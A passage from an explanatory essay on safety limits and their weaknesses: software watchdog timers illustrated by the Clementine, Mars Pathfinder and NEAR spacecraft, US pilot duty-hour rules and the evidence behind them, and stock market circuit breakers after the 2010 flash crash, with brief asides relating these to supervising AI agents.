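            halt              # no signal, so the watchdog resets the computer
    set every count to 0
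    signal the watchdog
```

A task that runs every 50 milliseconds should finish about 20 runs in a second, so its limits might be 18 and 22. The minimum catches a task that has stopped or slowed down, and the maximum catches one that is looping too fast. Resetting the counts to zero means that each task must complete enough new runs before the next signal. The reset also protects against a crash that sends the program into the monitor at the wrong moment, because the counts will probably be too low.

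To find the limits, Ganssle suggests running the product's full set of tests for a day or a week while the monitor records the lowest and highest count for each task. But a task that starts once an hour would fail a one-second check almost every time, so the designer has to leave it out or give it a separate, much longer limit.

### Three spacecraft

The American probe Clementine mapped the Moon for two months in early 1994 and then set off for the asteroid Geographos. The computer that could fire the probe's thrusters had a built-in watchdog, but the team did not use it, despite the lead software designer's objections. They relied on a software timeout to stop a thruster that fired for too long. On 7 May the computer hung while a thruster was firing, and the timeout stopped working too.

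According to *Clementine goes off course*, the thruster fired for 11 minutes, which used up almost all the probe's fuel and left it spinning 80 times a minute. Controllers spent 20 minutes sending software resets, which had no effect on the hung computer. A hardware reset restarted it, but they had to abandon the asteroid visit because so little fuel was left. If the fuel drained at a steady rate, a watchdog that reset the computer after ten seconds would have limited the loss to about 1.5% of the fuel left when the firing began.

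Whether a simple watchdog would have tripped depends on how the computer failed, and accounts differ. The Aerospace Corporation's *Lessons from Mistakes* reports that the computer froze immediately after a command to fire a thruster. If so, the signals would have stopped and any watchdog would have tripped. Ganssle thinks the program ran erratically and turned on the thrusters itself. A program that can do that might also signal a watchdog by accident, and Clementine's software team conceded that a simple one might not have caught the fault.

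Clementine's computer had already handled some 3,000 errors of the kind that preceded the failure, and controllers had needed to send about 16 hardware resets. The National Research Council's *Mission Implementation* found that the spacecraft had launched before its team finished writing and testing the software, and that the team was exhausted by the end of the lunar mapping.

Mars Pathfinder, which landed in July 1997, is the usual example of a watchdog saving a mission. Its computer began resetting itself on Mars, and engineers found and corrected the fault from Earth. In *What really happened on Mars?*, Reeves (1997), who led the spacecraft's software team, describes one task checking whether another had met its deadline. In the slightly different popular version, told for instance in *Mars Rover Experience with Threads*, a watchdog timer ran out.

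The computer exchanged data with its instruments in a cycle of an eighth of a second. One task distributed the data from each cycle, and a scheduling task then set up the next. The fault arose in four steps:

1. A low-priority weather task locked a shared list so that no other task could change it.
2. Before it could release the lock, medium-priority tasks interrupted it and kept the processor busy.
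3. The high-priority distribution task needed the same list, so it had to wait for the weather task, which could not run.
4. The scheduling task started on time, found that distribution had not finished, and reset the computer.

Programmers call this priority inversion, because a low-priority task holds back a high-priority one. The reset broke the deadlock, and the computer kept the data it had already collected, but the spacecraft had to postpone the rest of that day's planned work until the next day. Engineers reproduced the fault in the laboratory in less than 18 hours. They corrected it by changing a setting so that a task holding a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most important task waiting for that lock.

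The distinction between a watchdog timer and a deadline check matters because the check ran on the same processor as the fault. It worked because the scheduling task could still run, having a higher priority than the tasks blocking the others. A failure that stopped the whole processor, like Clementine's, would have stopped the check too.

Pathfinder also shows how a reliable reset can make engineers more willing to tolerate a fault. The team had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it. They gave it a low priority, which was reasonable with a landing to prepare for, partly because they knew the computer would reset and recover. But their tests had not covered the heavier load of data and scientific work that the spacecraft would handle on Mars, and the fault appeared more readily under that load.

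The third case, the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR) probe, is weaker evidence for watchdogs than its reputation suggests. The Aerospace Corporation says that NEAR's engineers had learned from Clementine to build the watchdog into the hardware. In its account, NEAR had a similar computer crash and fired its thrusters thousands of times, but the watchdog instantly cut off each firing and the probe survived.

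NEAR survived, but its review board found a more complicated sequence of events. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert et al., 1999) traces the start of the trouble to a safety threshold that was too tight, which aborted an engine burn, and to a missing command in the script that should have cleaned up afterwards. The probe then began a series of thruster sessions to reduce unwanted rotation. A rule in a separate processor limited each session to 300 seconds and switched control to a backup for the probe's orientation computer if a session ran over.

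Switching computers did not solve the problem, and after five switches the rule stopped intervening, as its designers had programmed it to. Eight more sessions followed over the next seven hours, the longest lasting over 1,000 seconds. The board concluded that NEAR probably burned most of the lost fuel in this period. Its figures support that, since all 15 sessions lasted an estimated 7,910 seconds in total and the first seven can account for at most 2,100 of them. The probe lost 29 kilograms of fuel and reached its asteroid 13 months late with almost no margin. The board never fully explained why the probe took so long to recover.

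A cap on the number of trips prevents a computer with a permanent fault from restarting or switching forever. But once the cap is reached, something else has to keep the system safe. When NEAR reached its cap, the rule stopped applying and the thrusters were still available.

### Keeping the program away from its watchdog

Ganssle was present when a watchdog failed on a gauge that measured hot steel by passing gamma rays through it. Defective hardware crashed the program, and the watchdog correctly closed a lead shutter over the radioactive source. A vice-president of engineering then put his head in the path of the beam. The crashed program was still executing code, which happened to satisfy the watchdog, and the shutter reopened.

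A watchdog with a window or a challenge might have rejected those stray signals. But the gauge's restart rule was also bad, because it let the program undo the trip. The early American train controller described above was safer in this respect, since a driver who had let go had to return the handle to off before power came back. The program could not have exposed him if the shutter had stayed closed until a person reopened it.

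Ganssle bases his design rules on the assumption that a crashed program may do anything, so the watchdog needs its own clock and hardware. A timer on the same chip as the processor often shares its clock, so if the clock stops, the timer stops too. *In Compliance Magazine* adds that shared memory and shared power can also disable both at once. For a separate watchdog, Ganssle suggests a second, very simple processor that costs about 50 cents.

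The program must also be unable to change the watchdog's settings, which chip makers have only partly achieved. Some chips require a code before the program can alter the timer, but a runaway program may contain the instructions that supply the code. One Motorola design lets the program set the timer only once but still lets it change where the processor goes after a reset, so a crash could prevent recovery even if the timer works.

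When the watchdog trips, it should reset everything the program could have disturbed. Restarting only the processor can leave a motor controller or a radio in whatever state the crashed program left it in. The equipment may also need protection during the restart. Ganssle gives the example of a pacemaker that might need backup hardware to supply a few beats if the computer is slow to restart.

A watchdog should record each trip. Ganssle once investigated a product that customers said had become slow. A bad connection was crashing the program up to several thousand times a second, and the watchdog was restarting it so quickly that users noticed only the delay. Some watchdogs store the reason for a trip, such as a late signal or a wrong answer, in memory that survives the reset. The startup program can then count the resets and switch to a limited safe mode if there are too many in a row. But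 a record only helps if somebody acts on it, and Clementine's controllers already knew about all 16 earlier resets because they had sent them.

A watchdog also needs testing, because it may sit idle for years before it is needed. Analog Devices describes a circuit in which the processor deliberately signals too early, or not at all, and checks that the watchdog responds, while a gate keeps the response from having any other effect. A locomotive's alerter is tested in a similar way, by letting it run out before the train leaves its first terminal.

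### Punctual but wrong

Researchers on dependable computing distinguish timing failures, in which a system delivers its result too early, too late or never, from content failures, in which the result is wrong. Watchdogs detect timing failures, so if a brake controller calculates the wrong pressure on schedule every 10 milliseconds, all its tasks still check in and the timer never expires.

Ganssle makes the same point about corrupt data, which a watchdog catches only if it disrupts the running of the program. One example is a kitchen extractor fan that started flashing its lights and ran at high speed whichever speed button its owner pressed. It responded to the buttons, so at least part of its program was still running, and only switching it off at the circuit breaker fixed it. Sequence checks and challenges catch some of these faults, because some also disrupt the order of the program or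 the processor's arithmetic. But a program can still run every routine in the right order on bad data, or follow a flawed design exactly. Heartbeats from AI agents have the same limitation.

The simplest way to catch a wrong result is to reject values that make no sense, such as a fan speed that does not exist. A stronger method is to calculate the answer twice. Siewiorek and Narasimhan describe how Airbus pairs its flight-control computers, with one issuing commands and the other calculating what they should be. If the two differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the pair disconnects and another takes over. Designers have to set the amount and duration loosely enough that healthy computers stay connected, but tightly enough to keep wrong commands from reaching the aircraft, which is much the same trade-off as in choosing a watchdog's interval.

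Comparing two answers fails if both computers make the same mistake. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after a calculation left over from Ariane 4 produced a number too large for the software to handle. The system treated this as a hardware failure and switched to a backup, but the backup ran the same software, hit the same error and shut down too. Airbus reduces this risk by using two types of computer and having different teams write the software for each pair. This costs far more than a timer and requires a second way of working out the right answer.

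## Duty limits for pilots

Duty limits cap pilots' hours because pilots get tired. The aircraft itself can leave again within an hour of landing if a fresh crew takes over. The limits are based on the assumption that a pilot's failure rate, the chance of a mistake in the next moment given none so far, rises with time on duty. If the rate stayed constant, changing crews after ten hours would not improve safety.

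Regulators count hours partly because anyone can check them, while fatigue is hard to measure. Goode (2003) pointed out in *Are pilots at risk of accidents due to fatigue?* that a breath test can detect alcohol, but no test can detect fatigue before or after an accident.

Until 2014, American rules effectively let airlines keep pilots on duty for 16 hours at any time of day. An earlier attempt to tighten them failed, largely because airlines objected to the cost, according to *Regulating Rest* (Werfelman, 2012). In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The National Transportation Safety Board did not list fatigue as a cause but urged action on it, and in 2010 Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to write new limits.

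### The American limits

The resulting rules, known as Part 117 and set out in the FAA's *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2022), limit two quantities for each working day. The first is flight time, roughly the time a pilot spends at the controls. Pilots in a two-person crew may fly for 9 hours if they report for work between 05:00 and 19:59, and for 8 hours if they report at night. The second is the flight duty period, which starts when the pilot has to report and ends when the aircraft parks after the last flight. It includes preparation and any waiting between flights. Its limit depends on the scheduled start and the number of flights:

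| Scheduled start | 1 flight | 4 flights | 7 or more flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–03:59 | 9 h | 9 h | 9 h |
| 04:00–04:59 | 10 h | 10 h | 9 h |
| 05:00–05:59 | 12 h | 12 h | 10.5 h |
| 06:00–06:59 | 13 h | 12 h | 10.5 h |
| 07:00–11:59 | 14 h | 13 h | 11.5 h |
| 12:00–12:59 | 13 h | 13 h | 11.5 h |
| 13:00–16:59 | 12 h | 12 h | 10.5 h |
| 17:00–21:59 | 12 h | 11 h | 9 h |
| 22:00–22:59 | 11 h | 10 h | 9 h |
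| 23:00–23:59 | 10 h | 9 h | 9 h |

The limits are shortest for duty that runs through the early morning, because people are sleepiest between about 2 and 6 a.m. They also fall as the number of flights rises, because each flight adds a takeoff and a landing, the most demanding parts of the job.

Pilots whose body clocks have not adjusted to a new time zone have a duty limit half an hour shorter, based on the time at the last place they were adjusted to. The rules treat them as adjusted after 72 hours in the new region or 36 consecutive hours off duty. Sleep specialists had told the FAA's advisory committee that the body clock shifts by only about an hour a day. The committee, which included pilots and airlines, decided from its own experience that pilots could adjust faster, and the FAA agreed.

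Airlines can extend the duty period by carrying more pilots and giving them somewhere to sleep. The limit then ranges from 13 hours, for three pilots with only a reclining seat to rest in, to 19 hours, for four pilots with bunks and a morning start. Flight time may reach 13 hours with three pilots and 17 with four.

Before each duty period, a pilot must have at least 10 hours off, including an opportunity for 8 hours of uninterrupted sleep. Pilots must also have 30 consecutive hours free of duty every week. Longer-term caps stop airlines from scheduling the daily maximum indefinitely. Pilots may work no more than 60 hours of flight duty in any 7 days, which five 12-hour days would use up, and no more than 190 in any 28. Their flight time may not exceed 100 hours in 28 days or 1,000 hours in a year.

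A duty limit cannot take effect in mid-air, so the rules allow extensions. If a delay occurs before takeoff, the captain and the airline may together extend the duty period by up to 2 hours. If the delay occurs after takeoff, they may extend the period for as long as the crew needs to land safely at the destination or an alternative airport. The airline must report any extension of more than 30 minutes to the FAA within ten days, and a pilot may have only one such extension before the next 30-hour rest.

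### One crew's day

Suppose two pilots, both adjusted to local time, report at 06:30 to fly four two-hour flights. They need an hour to prepare and 50 minutes on the ground between flights. Their flight time is 8 hours, under the limit of 9. Their duty period is 11.5 hours, under the limit of 12, so they can expect to park at 18:00, half an hour before they have to.

Fog then holds them at the gate for two hours before the third flight. They would now finish at 20:00, an hour and a half over the limit. The captain and the airline can agree to extend the limit to 20:30, and the airline must report the extension. If another hour's delay appears before the last takeoff, the crew cannot legally leave, and the airline has to find other pilots or cancel. If that hour comes from queueing to land instead, they finish at 21:00. If the airline releases them from duty at 21:15, it cannot have them report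 again before 07:15.

If the same crew had reported half an hour later, at 07:00, their limit would have been 13 hours and they could have finished an hour and a half later. A pilots' union objected that reporting one minute later can change the limit by an hour, and suggested a formula that would change it gradually. The FAA kept the table because pilots can look up a limit faster than they can calculate it.

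### The evidence for the hours

Goode, an FAA economist, compared how long pilots had been on duty when accidents happened with the hours that pilots usually worked. He took 55 airline accidents from 1978 to 1999 that involved human factors and had a record of the pilots' previous 72 hours. He took the usual hours from one month of captains' schedules at ten airlines in 1999. If time on duty did not affect the risk of an accident, each part of the working day would account for the same share of accidents as of all duty hours.

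| Hour of the duty period | Share of duty hours | Accidents | Accidents expected if time made no difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 35% | 15 | 19.0 | 0.79 |
| 4–6 | 33% | 15 | 17.9 | 0.84 |
| 7–9 | 23% | 14 | 12.6 | 1.11 |
| 10–12 | 9% | 8 | 4.9 | 1.65 |
| 13 or more | 1% | 3 | 0.5 | 5.62 |

Eleven accidents occurred in the tenth hour or later, when about five would be expected, which is fair evidence that risk rises with time on duty. The last ratio is much weaker evidence because it is based on only three accidents. With so few, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 16. Those three accidents also contribute about three-quarters of the test statistic that Goode uses to claim high statistical significance.

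The comparison also does not fully separate fatigue from other changes during the working day. Long duty periods often end at night. They also begin with preparation on the ground, where crashes are unlikely, so the first hours would look safer even if pilots never tired. Goode warned that the results depend on accident and schedule data from different periods being comparable. He found no point at which risk jumped, so his data support having a limit but do not show where to set it.

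The FAA used Goode's study in its 2012 rule, *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements*, but relied more on shift-work researchers Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker's review of accidents in other jobs. Three studies in that review suggested that the risk of an accident in the twelfth hour of a shift was more than double the risk in the eighth, which would mean growth of at least 19% an hour. Studies of truck drivers also found a steady but slower rise. A consultants' report for the cargo airlines found an increase in aviation accidents only from the fifteenth hour. The FAA gave that report less weight because it was based on far fewer accidents, and noted that the cargo airlines themselves had proposed limits of 11 hours at night and 13 by day.

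The FAA had less evidence for the finer details. Sleep scientists Gregory Belenky and Curtis Graeber told the agency that there was "no scientific basis" for varying the limits by departure time. The FAA replied with research on night work, including a NASA report that three-quarters of night workers felt sleepy on every shift. It knew of no study that measured how pilots' performance changed with the number of flights, only surveys in which pilots reported feeling more tired. It therefore usually did not reduce the limit until the fifth flight, whereas European rules reduced it sooner.

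Much of the table came out of negotiation between these positions. For night duty, the federal occupational health institute wanted a limit of 8 hours, cargo airlines wanted 11, and the FAA chose 9. The FAA also raised several early-morning limits after a computer model of fatigue suggested that its first proposal was stricter than necessary. The research supports shorter hours at night and some limit on long days, but it is not precise enough to set those limits to the half hour.

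### What the clock misses

On 18 February 2007, a Shuttle America jet ran off the end of a snowy runway in Cleveland. The captain had been on duty for 9 hours and 40 minutes. Even today's rules would have allowed him 12 hours, the limit for a pilot who starts between 5 and 6 a.m. and flies three flights. But he had slept for only about one of the previous 32 hours. He had insomnia and had got up at 2 a.m. to travel from Louisville to start work in Atlanta.

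*The Effects of Commuting on Pilot Fatigue* (2011), a National Research Council study that Congress ordered after the Colgan crash, identifies three main sources of dangerous fatigue: being awake for more than about 16 hours, sleeping less than about 6 hours before work, and working when the body expects to sleep. Part 117 deals directly with the last of these. Time on duty is only a rough guide to time awake, and a rest period gives a pilot the opportunity to sleep but doesn't guarantee it.

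Commuting widens the gap between time on duty and time awake, because many American pilots live far from the airport where their work begins and the trip there does not count as duty. In one of the National Research Council's examples, a pilot living in Portland, Oregon, wakes at 3 a.m. after five hours' sleep, flies to San Francisco as a passenger and reports at 8 a.m. After three flights and 13 hours on duty, the most that the table allows, the pilot has been awake for 18 hours. A pilot who travels the evening before and sleeps near the airport has been awake for 14 and a half hours at the end of the same duty.

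The rules rely on pilots to fill this gap. Each must declare before a flight that he or she is fit for duty, and the airline must remove anyone who reports being too tired. This check depends on pilots' willingness to report fatigue and on their ability to judge their own alertness, which gets worse as they tire. The Shuttle America captain knew he was exhausted, but a month earlier the airline had warned him that he could lose his job if he was absent again. The FAA had proposed that airlines also assess their pilots for fatigue, then dropped the idea as too costly or impractical.

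Accident records can't show how much fatigue from commuting adds to the risk of an accident. The National Research Council found 863 airline accidents between 1982 and 2010 for which the NTSB had determined a cause. The NTSB listed pilot fatigue as a cause or contributing factor in nine of them, and commuting seemed to have played a part in only one. Nine is probably an undercount, since fatigue leaves no trace in wreckage. The council also didn't know how many pilots fly tired without having an accident, so it couldn't calculate the risk per tired flight. It found no systematic data on how pilots commute, and couldn't say how much more dangerous a bad commute is than a good one.

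Limits on duty hours do catch some cases of fatigue. In June 1999, an American Airlines jet overran a runway at Little Rock, killing eleven people. Both pilots had reportedly slept normally the night before, but the NTSB still listed fatigue as a contributing factor. The crash came 13 hours and 6 minutes into a three-flight duty day, for which today's table of limits allows at most 13 hours before any extension.

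### Replacing a fixed limit with measurements

An airline can exceed the limits if it runs a fatigue risk management system, a programme for continuously collecting and acting on data about its pilots' fatigue. It has to convince the FAA that the alternative is at least as safe as the standard rule. The airline sets out which rule it wants to depart from, how tired pilots are likely to be, what it will do to reduce the risk and how it will monitor the results.

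Delta Air Lines used this route to change a rule on rest during flights. When three pilots share a long flight, they take breaks in turn. Part 117 gives the pilot who will land the aircraft two consecutive hours of rest in the second half of the duty period. On the shorter of these flights, this forced the landing pilot to take the last of the three breaks. Most landing pilots had previously preferred the second break, which fell between meal services, when the cabin was quieter.

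The rule was meant to ensure that the landing pilot had woken recently, but the last break is not always a good time to sleep. Gander, Mangie and colleagues (2017) describe the case in *Preparing Safety Cases for Operating Outside Prescriptive Fatigue Risk Management Regulations*. They examined a month's schedule of 4,151 flights and found that on many of them, the last break came in the late morning or the evening by the pilot's body clock, when falling asleep is hard.

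The FAA wanted a trial, so it suspended the rule for a study in which pilots filled in 280 surveys about their breaks and how tired they felt as the aircraft began its descent. About 95% of the landing pilots chose the second break. Sleep and tiredness did not differ noticeably between the second and third breaks. Pilots slept an average of 85 minutes in the third break, and based on the statistical analysis, sleep in the second differed by no more than about 8 minutes either way. The FAA approved the change in 2014.

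The study was modest. Pilots estimated their own sleep, Delta funded the work, and Gander and colleagues acknowledged having no data to justify treating differences under 13 minutes as unimportant. Still, the FAA demanded this evidence for a change that mostly restored what pilots had done before. Such evidence is slow and expensive to produce, which helps explain why most airlines follow the table for most of their flights.

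### The cargo exemption

The 2012 rule covers passenger airlines only. Cargo airlines may follow it or keep the old limits, which allow a two-pilot crew to work for 16 hours. The FAA originally proposed to cover cargo airlines too, arguing that the causes of fatigue are the same for everyone.

The FAA dropped cargo airlines from the rule because of the cost. It estimated that including them would cost $306 million over ten years. Preventing one fatal cargo crash was worth between $20 million and $33 million, so the rule would have had to prevent roughly 9 to 15 such crashes to pay for itself. Even for passenger flights, the estimated cost of $390 million exceeded the central estimate of the benefits, $376 million, and the FAA relied on benefits it had not quantified to make up the difference.

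The union representing UPS pilots challenged the cargo exemption in court, arguing that cargo pilots fly more at night and across more time zones, both of which the FAA had called causes of fatigue. Deborah Hersman, then chairman of the NTSB, said, "A tired pilot is a tired pilot." The FAA did not dispute that, but argued that a tired cargo pilot endangers fewer people. The exemption was still in the 2022 edition of the rules.

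The pilots based their argument on how likely a failure was, while the FAA based its argument on how much harm a failure would do. Both affect how strict a limit should be, but the FAA's figures counted mainly the value of the crew's lives and the aircraft. Werfelman reported the union's reply that cargo and passenger aircraft share the same airspace.

In August 2013 a UPS cargo jet crashed before dawn on its approach to Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. The NTSB listed the first officer's fatigue as a contributing factor, and attributed it to the time of day and to how she had used her time off. The accident was therefore stronger evidence that cargo pilots fly tired than that shorter duty hours would have saved these two.

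### When a limit bites

In December 2025, stricter duty limits for pilots halted much of India's air travel. The changes, the last of which took effect on 1 November, raised pilots' weekly rest from 36 to 48 hours and cut the night landings each could make in a week from six to two. IndiGo, which carries more than half of India's domestic passengers, did not have enough pilots available to fly its schedule under the new rules. It cancelled about 2,500 flights between 3 and 5 December alone, stranding hundreds of thousands of people.

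The government responded by exempting IndiGo from the new night limits until 10 February 2026. The regulator later fined the airline, blaming poor planning and a schedule with too little slack. Airlines had known about the rules since January 2024, and IndiGo's competitors coped much better, so the crisis reflects poor preparation more than a problem with the limits. But the regulator gave way within days when the rule first had a serious effect, which shows how hard it is to enforce a limit on an operator too large to stop.

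American trucking offers evidence of a less visible drawback. Truck drivers may generally drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour window. For decades, many recorded their hours on paper, which was easy to falsify. From December 2017, most had to use an electronic device connected to the engine. *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small trucking firms with the largest ones, most of which already used such devices.

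Violations of the hours limits fell sharply after enforcement began, especially among small firms. Crashes did not measurably fall, and citations for speeding and other unsafe driving rose. Drivers who are paid by the mile and can no longer exceed the limit are probably trying to cover more miles in the hours they have. Citations are an imperfect measure because they also depend on where police are looking, but the better-enforced limit seems to have shifted some of the risk from tired driving to fast driving. A limit on hours still allows people to work faster unless something else restrains them.

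### One pilot in the cockpit

Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone, which regulators call "extended minimum crew operations". This would let two pilots cover some flights that now need three, and it is the closest airlines have come to running their automation with less supervision. A more ambitious proposal is to use a single pilot for the whole flight.

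Cruise is the obvious phase in which to start leaving one pilot at the controls, because the autopilot does most of the flying. Only about 10% of fatal accidents to commercial jets between 1999 and 2008 happened during cruise, according to Boeing figures cited by the National Research Council. But those flights had two pilots awake and checking each other's work, so the figures don't show how safe cruise would be with one. A lone pilot might fall asleep or collapse without anyone noticing. The resting pilot would also need time to wake up fully before taking over, because people are groggy and slow just after sleep. In the exposure formula, this time adds to the delay before help takes effect.

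The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported that in June 2025 it concluded that, with current cockpits, safety equivalent to two-pilot operation "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". More research and new technology would have to come first. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, before the agency reconsiders, it wants cockpit systems that, among other things, manage the pilot's workload and monitor the pilot's health. A lone pilot would therefore need something like a locomotive's alerter, which would probably have the same weaknesses.

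The conclusion applies to current cockpits, and EASA left open the possibility that better ones would pass. Pilots' unions nevertheless welcomed the pause, and the International Transport Workers' Federation has since joined their campaign to keep two pilots on every flight, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

The FAA once took the opposite approach to the burden of proof for smaller aircraft. In 1984 it began granting exemptions that let a single pilot fly certain Cessna business jets designed for two pilots, reasoning that no data specifically showed this to be less safe. In September 2026 it announced in its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* that it would end the exemptions, citing safety concerns and a review that had found widespread failure to comply with their conditions.

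## Trading halts and price limits after the 2010 flash crash

A stock exchange, unlike an aircraft, can safely stop at any moment, so its circuit breakers can respond to prices as they move. Current US circuit breakers are largely a response to the flash crash of 6 May 2010. That day, a futures market paused for five seconds and began to recover, while many shares, which had no such pause, kept falling.

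### The flash crash

The crash began in E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Staff from two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated it together. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes their findings at length.

At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. It would try to sell 900 contracts if 10,000 had traded in that minute, and 7,200 if 80,000 had. It therefore sold fastest when trading was heaviest, and volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the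 day.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Buyers' standing orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, which was under 1% of their level that morning and about as many as the program alone had been selling every 24 seconds.

At that moment the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, sales of 1,100 contracts had just pushed the price down 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. This triggered a safeguard against cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4% in the 23 minutes after its low.

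Shares had no pause that applied on every exchange. The New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a single stock, and did so for Procter & Gamble 24 seconds after the futures hit their low. Accenture and 3M followed within about five minutes. But other exchanges kept trading these shares. CME Group noted that orders moved to these exchanges, where there may have been fewer buyers, and the three stocks kept falling. Nomura's *Flash Crash Retrospective* (2011) gives the same explanation for the extreme prices elsewhere. A local pause may just move activity to places without one, which would also be a problem for anyone trying to halt many AI agents at once.

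Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Some shares sold for a cent. Market makers, firms that must always offer to buy and sell, had met this duty with token bids they never expected anyone to accept. The exchanges later cancelled trades more than 60% away from a reference price, and the SEC banned the token bids.

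A market-wide circuit breaker already existed, but it did not trip. By the SEC's figures, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell at most 9.16% below its previous close, short of the 10% threshold. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rule did not allow a halt at that level after 2:30 p.m.

Many trading firms also had their own automatic pauses, which protected each firm but together removed the buyers that everyone else was relying on. The regulators concluded that one firm's withdrawal may have little effect, but a crisis can develop if many withdraw at once (reprinted on the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010).

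### The dispute over the cause

A day after the regulators published their report, CME Group (2010) objected to its emphasis on the fund's sell program. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume. The fund sold more than half of them while prices were rising again, and made less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall.

These figures are compatible with the regulators' account, in which the program had sold fewer than half its contracts when prices reached their low. But a seller's share of volume can understate its effect. The regulators found that in the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves. The fund needed buyers who would keep its contracts,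 and its program produced the largest net change in any trader's daily E-mini position that year. CME Group also had a stake in the argument, since the crash had started on its exchange.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders as buyers ran out. American prosecutors later said that a British trader, Navinder Sarao, had also contributed by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

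The evidence that the pause caused the recovery is fairly good but not conclusive. The futures began to recover within seconds of the pause, while the shares that had no pause kept falling. But this was a single event, and prices had already fallen so far that buyers might have returned anyway. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, which would make traders post their orders together instead of racing each other.

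### Halts for the whole market

Market-wide halts date from the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6% in a day. The commission that investigated it wanted trading in shares and futures to stop together. As Kodres explains in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, traders who cannot use one market will move to another.

Exchanges have changed the thresholds several times since. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the history:

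| In force from | Index | Falls that stop trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 and 400 points (then 12% and 19%) | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| 1997 | Dow | 350 and 550 points (then about 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1998 | Dow | 10%, 20% and 30% | Up to 1 hour; up to 2 hours; rest of day |
| 2013 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of day |

The early thresholds were set in points, so as the market rose, a smaller percentage fall could trigger a halt. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow stopped trading for half an hour. The fall was only 4.54%, and the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. After trading resumed, the index lost another 200 points and the market closed early, down 7.2%. SEC staff saw little evidence of a shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. The exchanges then switched to percentages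 and set the first threshold at 10%, which the market did not reach in the flash crash.

Under the present rule, a data processor compares the S&P 500 every second with its close on the previous trading day. If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, today's thresholds are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. If it reaches 5,580 at 11:00, trading in all shares and share options stops until 11:15.

Each stock then reopens with an auction on the exchange where it is listed. The exchange collects buy and sell orders and looks for the single price at which the most shares can trade. In practice, other exchanges wait for this auction before resuming trading in the stock.

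Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day. The index could therefore spend the rest of the session at 5,300, almost 12% down, without triggering another halt. A fall to 5,220 before 3:25 p.m. would halt trading for another 15 minutes. From 3:25 onwards only the 20% threshold applies, and a fall to 4,800 at any time ends trading for the day.

### From single-stock pauses to price bands

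The market-wide halt could not help a stock that collapsed while the index held up. Within weeks of the flash crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced a pause for individual stocks. If a stock's price moved 10% in either direction within five minutes, every American exchange stopped trading it for five minutes, and then its listing exchange reopened it. Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chairman, told the Senate that the pause would allow time to attract more buyers and sellers and establish a reasonable price. The rule covered S&P 500 stocks from June 2010, and from September it covered about a thousand large companies and some funds.

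These pauses began only after a trade at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy stock. Erroneous trades, which the exchange then cancelled, triggered the first pause, in shares of The Washington Post Company.

The replacement, called limit up–limit down, prevents such trades. It sets a price band around each stock during the regular session and forbids trading outside it. The regulators approved it in 2012, and exchanges began applying it in 2013. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the calculation:

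price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It changes only when the new average differs from the old one by at least 1%. The price band extends 5% above and below the reference price for large companies and heavily traded funds priced above $3, and 10% for most other stocks above $3. Cheaper stocks have wider bands. For the large companies and heavily traded funds, the band doubles in width during the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

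A large company's stock with a reference price of $25 has a price band from $23.75 to $26.25. If bad news leads sellers to lower their best offer to $23.75, a 15-second countdown starts, during which the stock can still trade, but not below $23.75. If buyers take the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues. Otherwise the stock pauses for five minutes and reopens with an auction. If the auction price is $22, the new band runs from $20.90 to $23.10.

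The countdown filters out many brief disturbances. In 2025 stocks entered it 97,195 times, but only 10,763 of those, about one in nine, led to a pause, an average of 43 a day across the market. About 65% of the pauses were in smaller companies' stocks priced at $3 or more.

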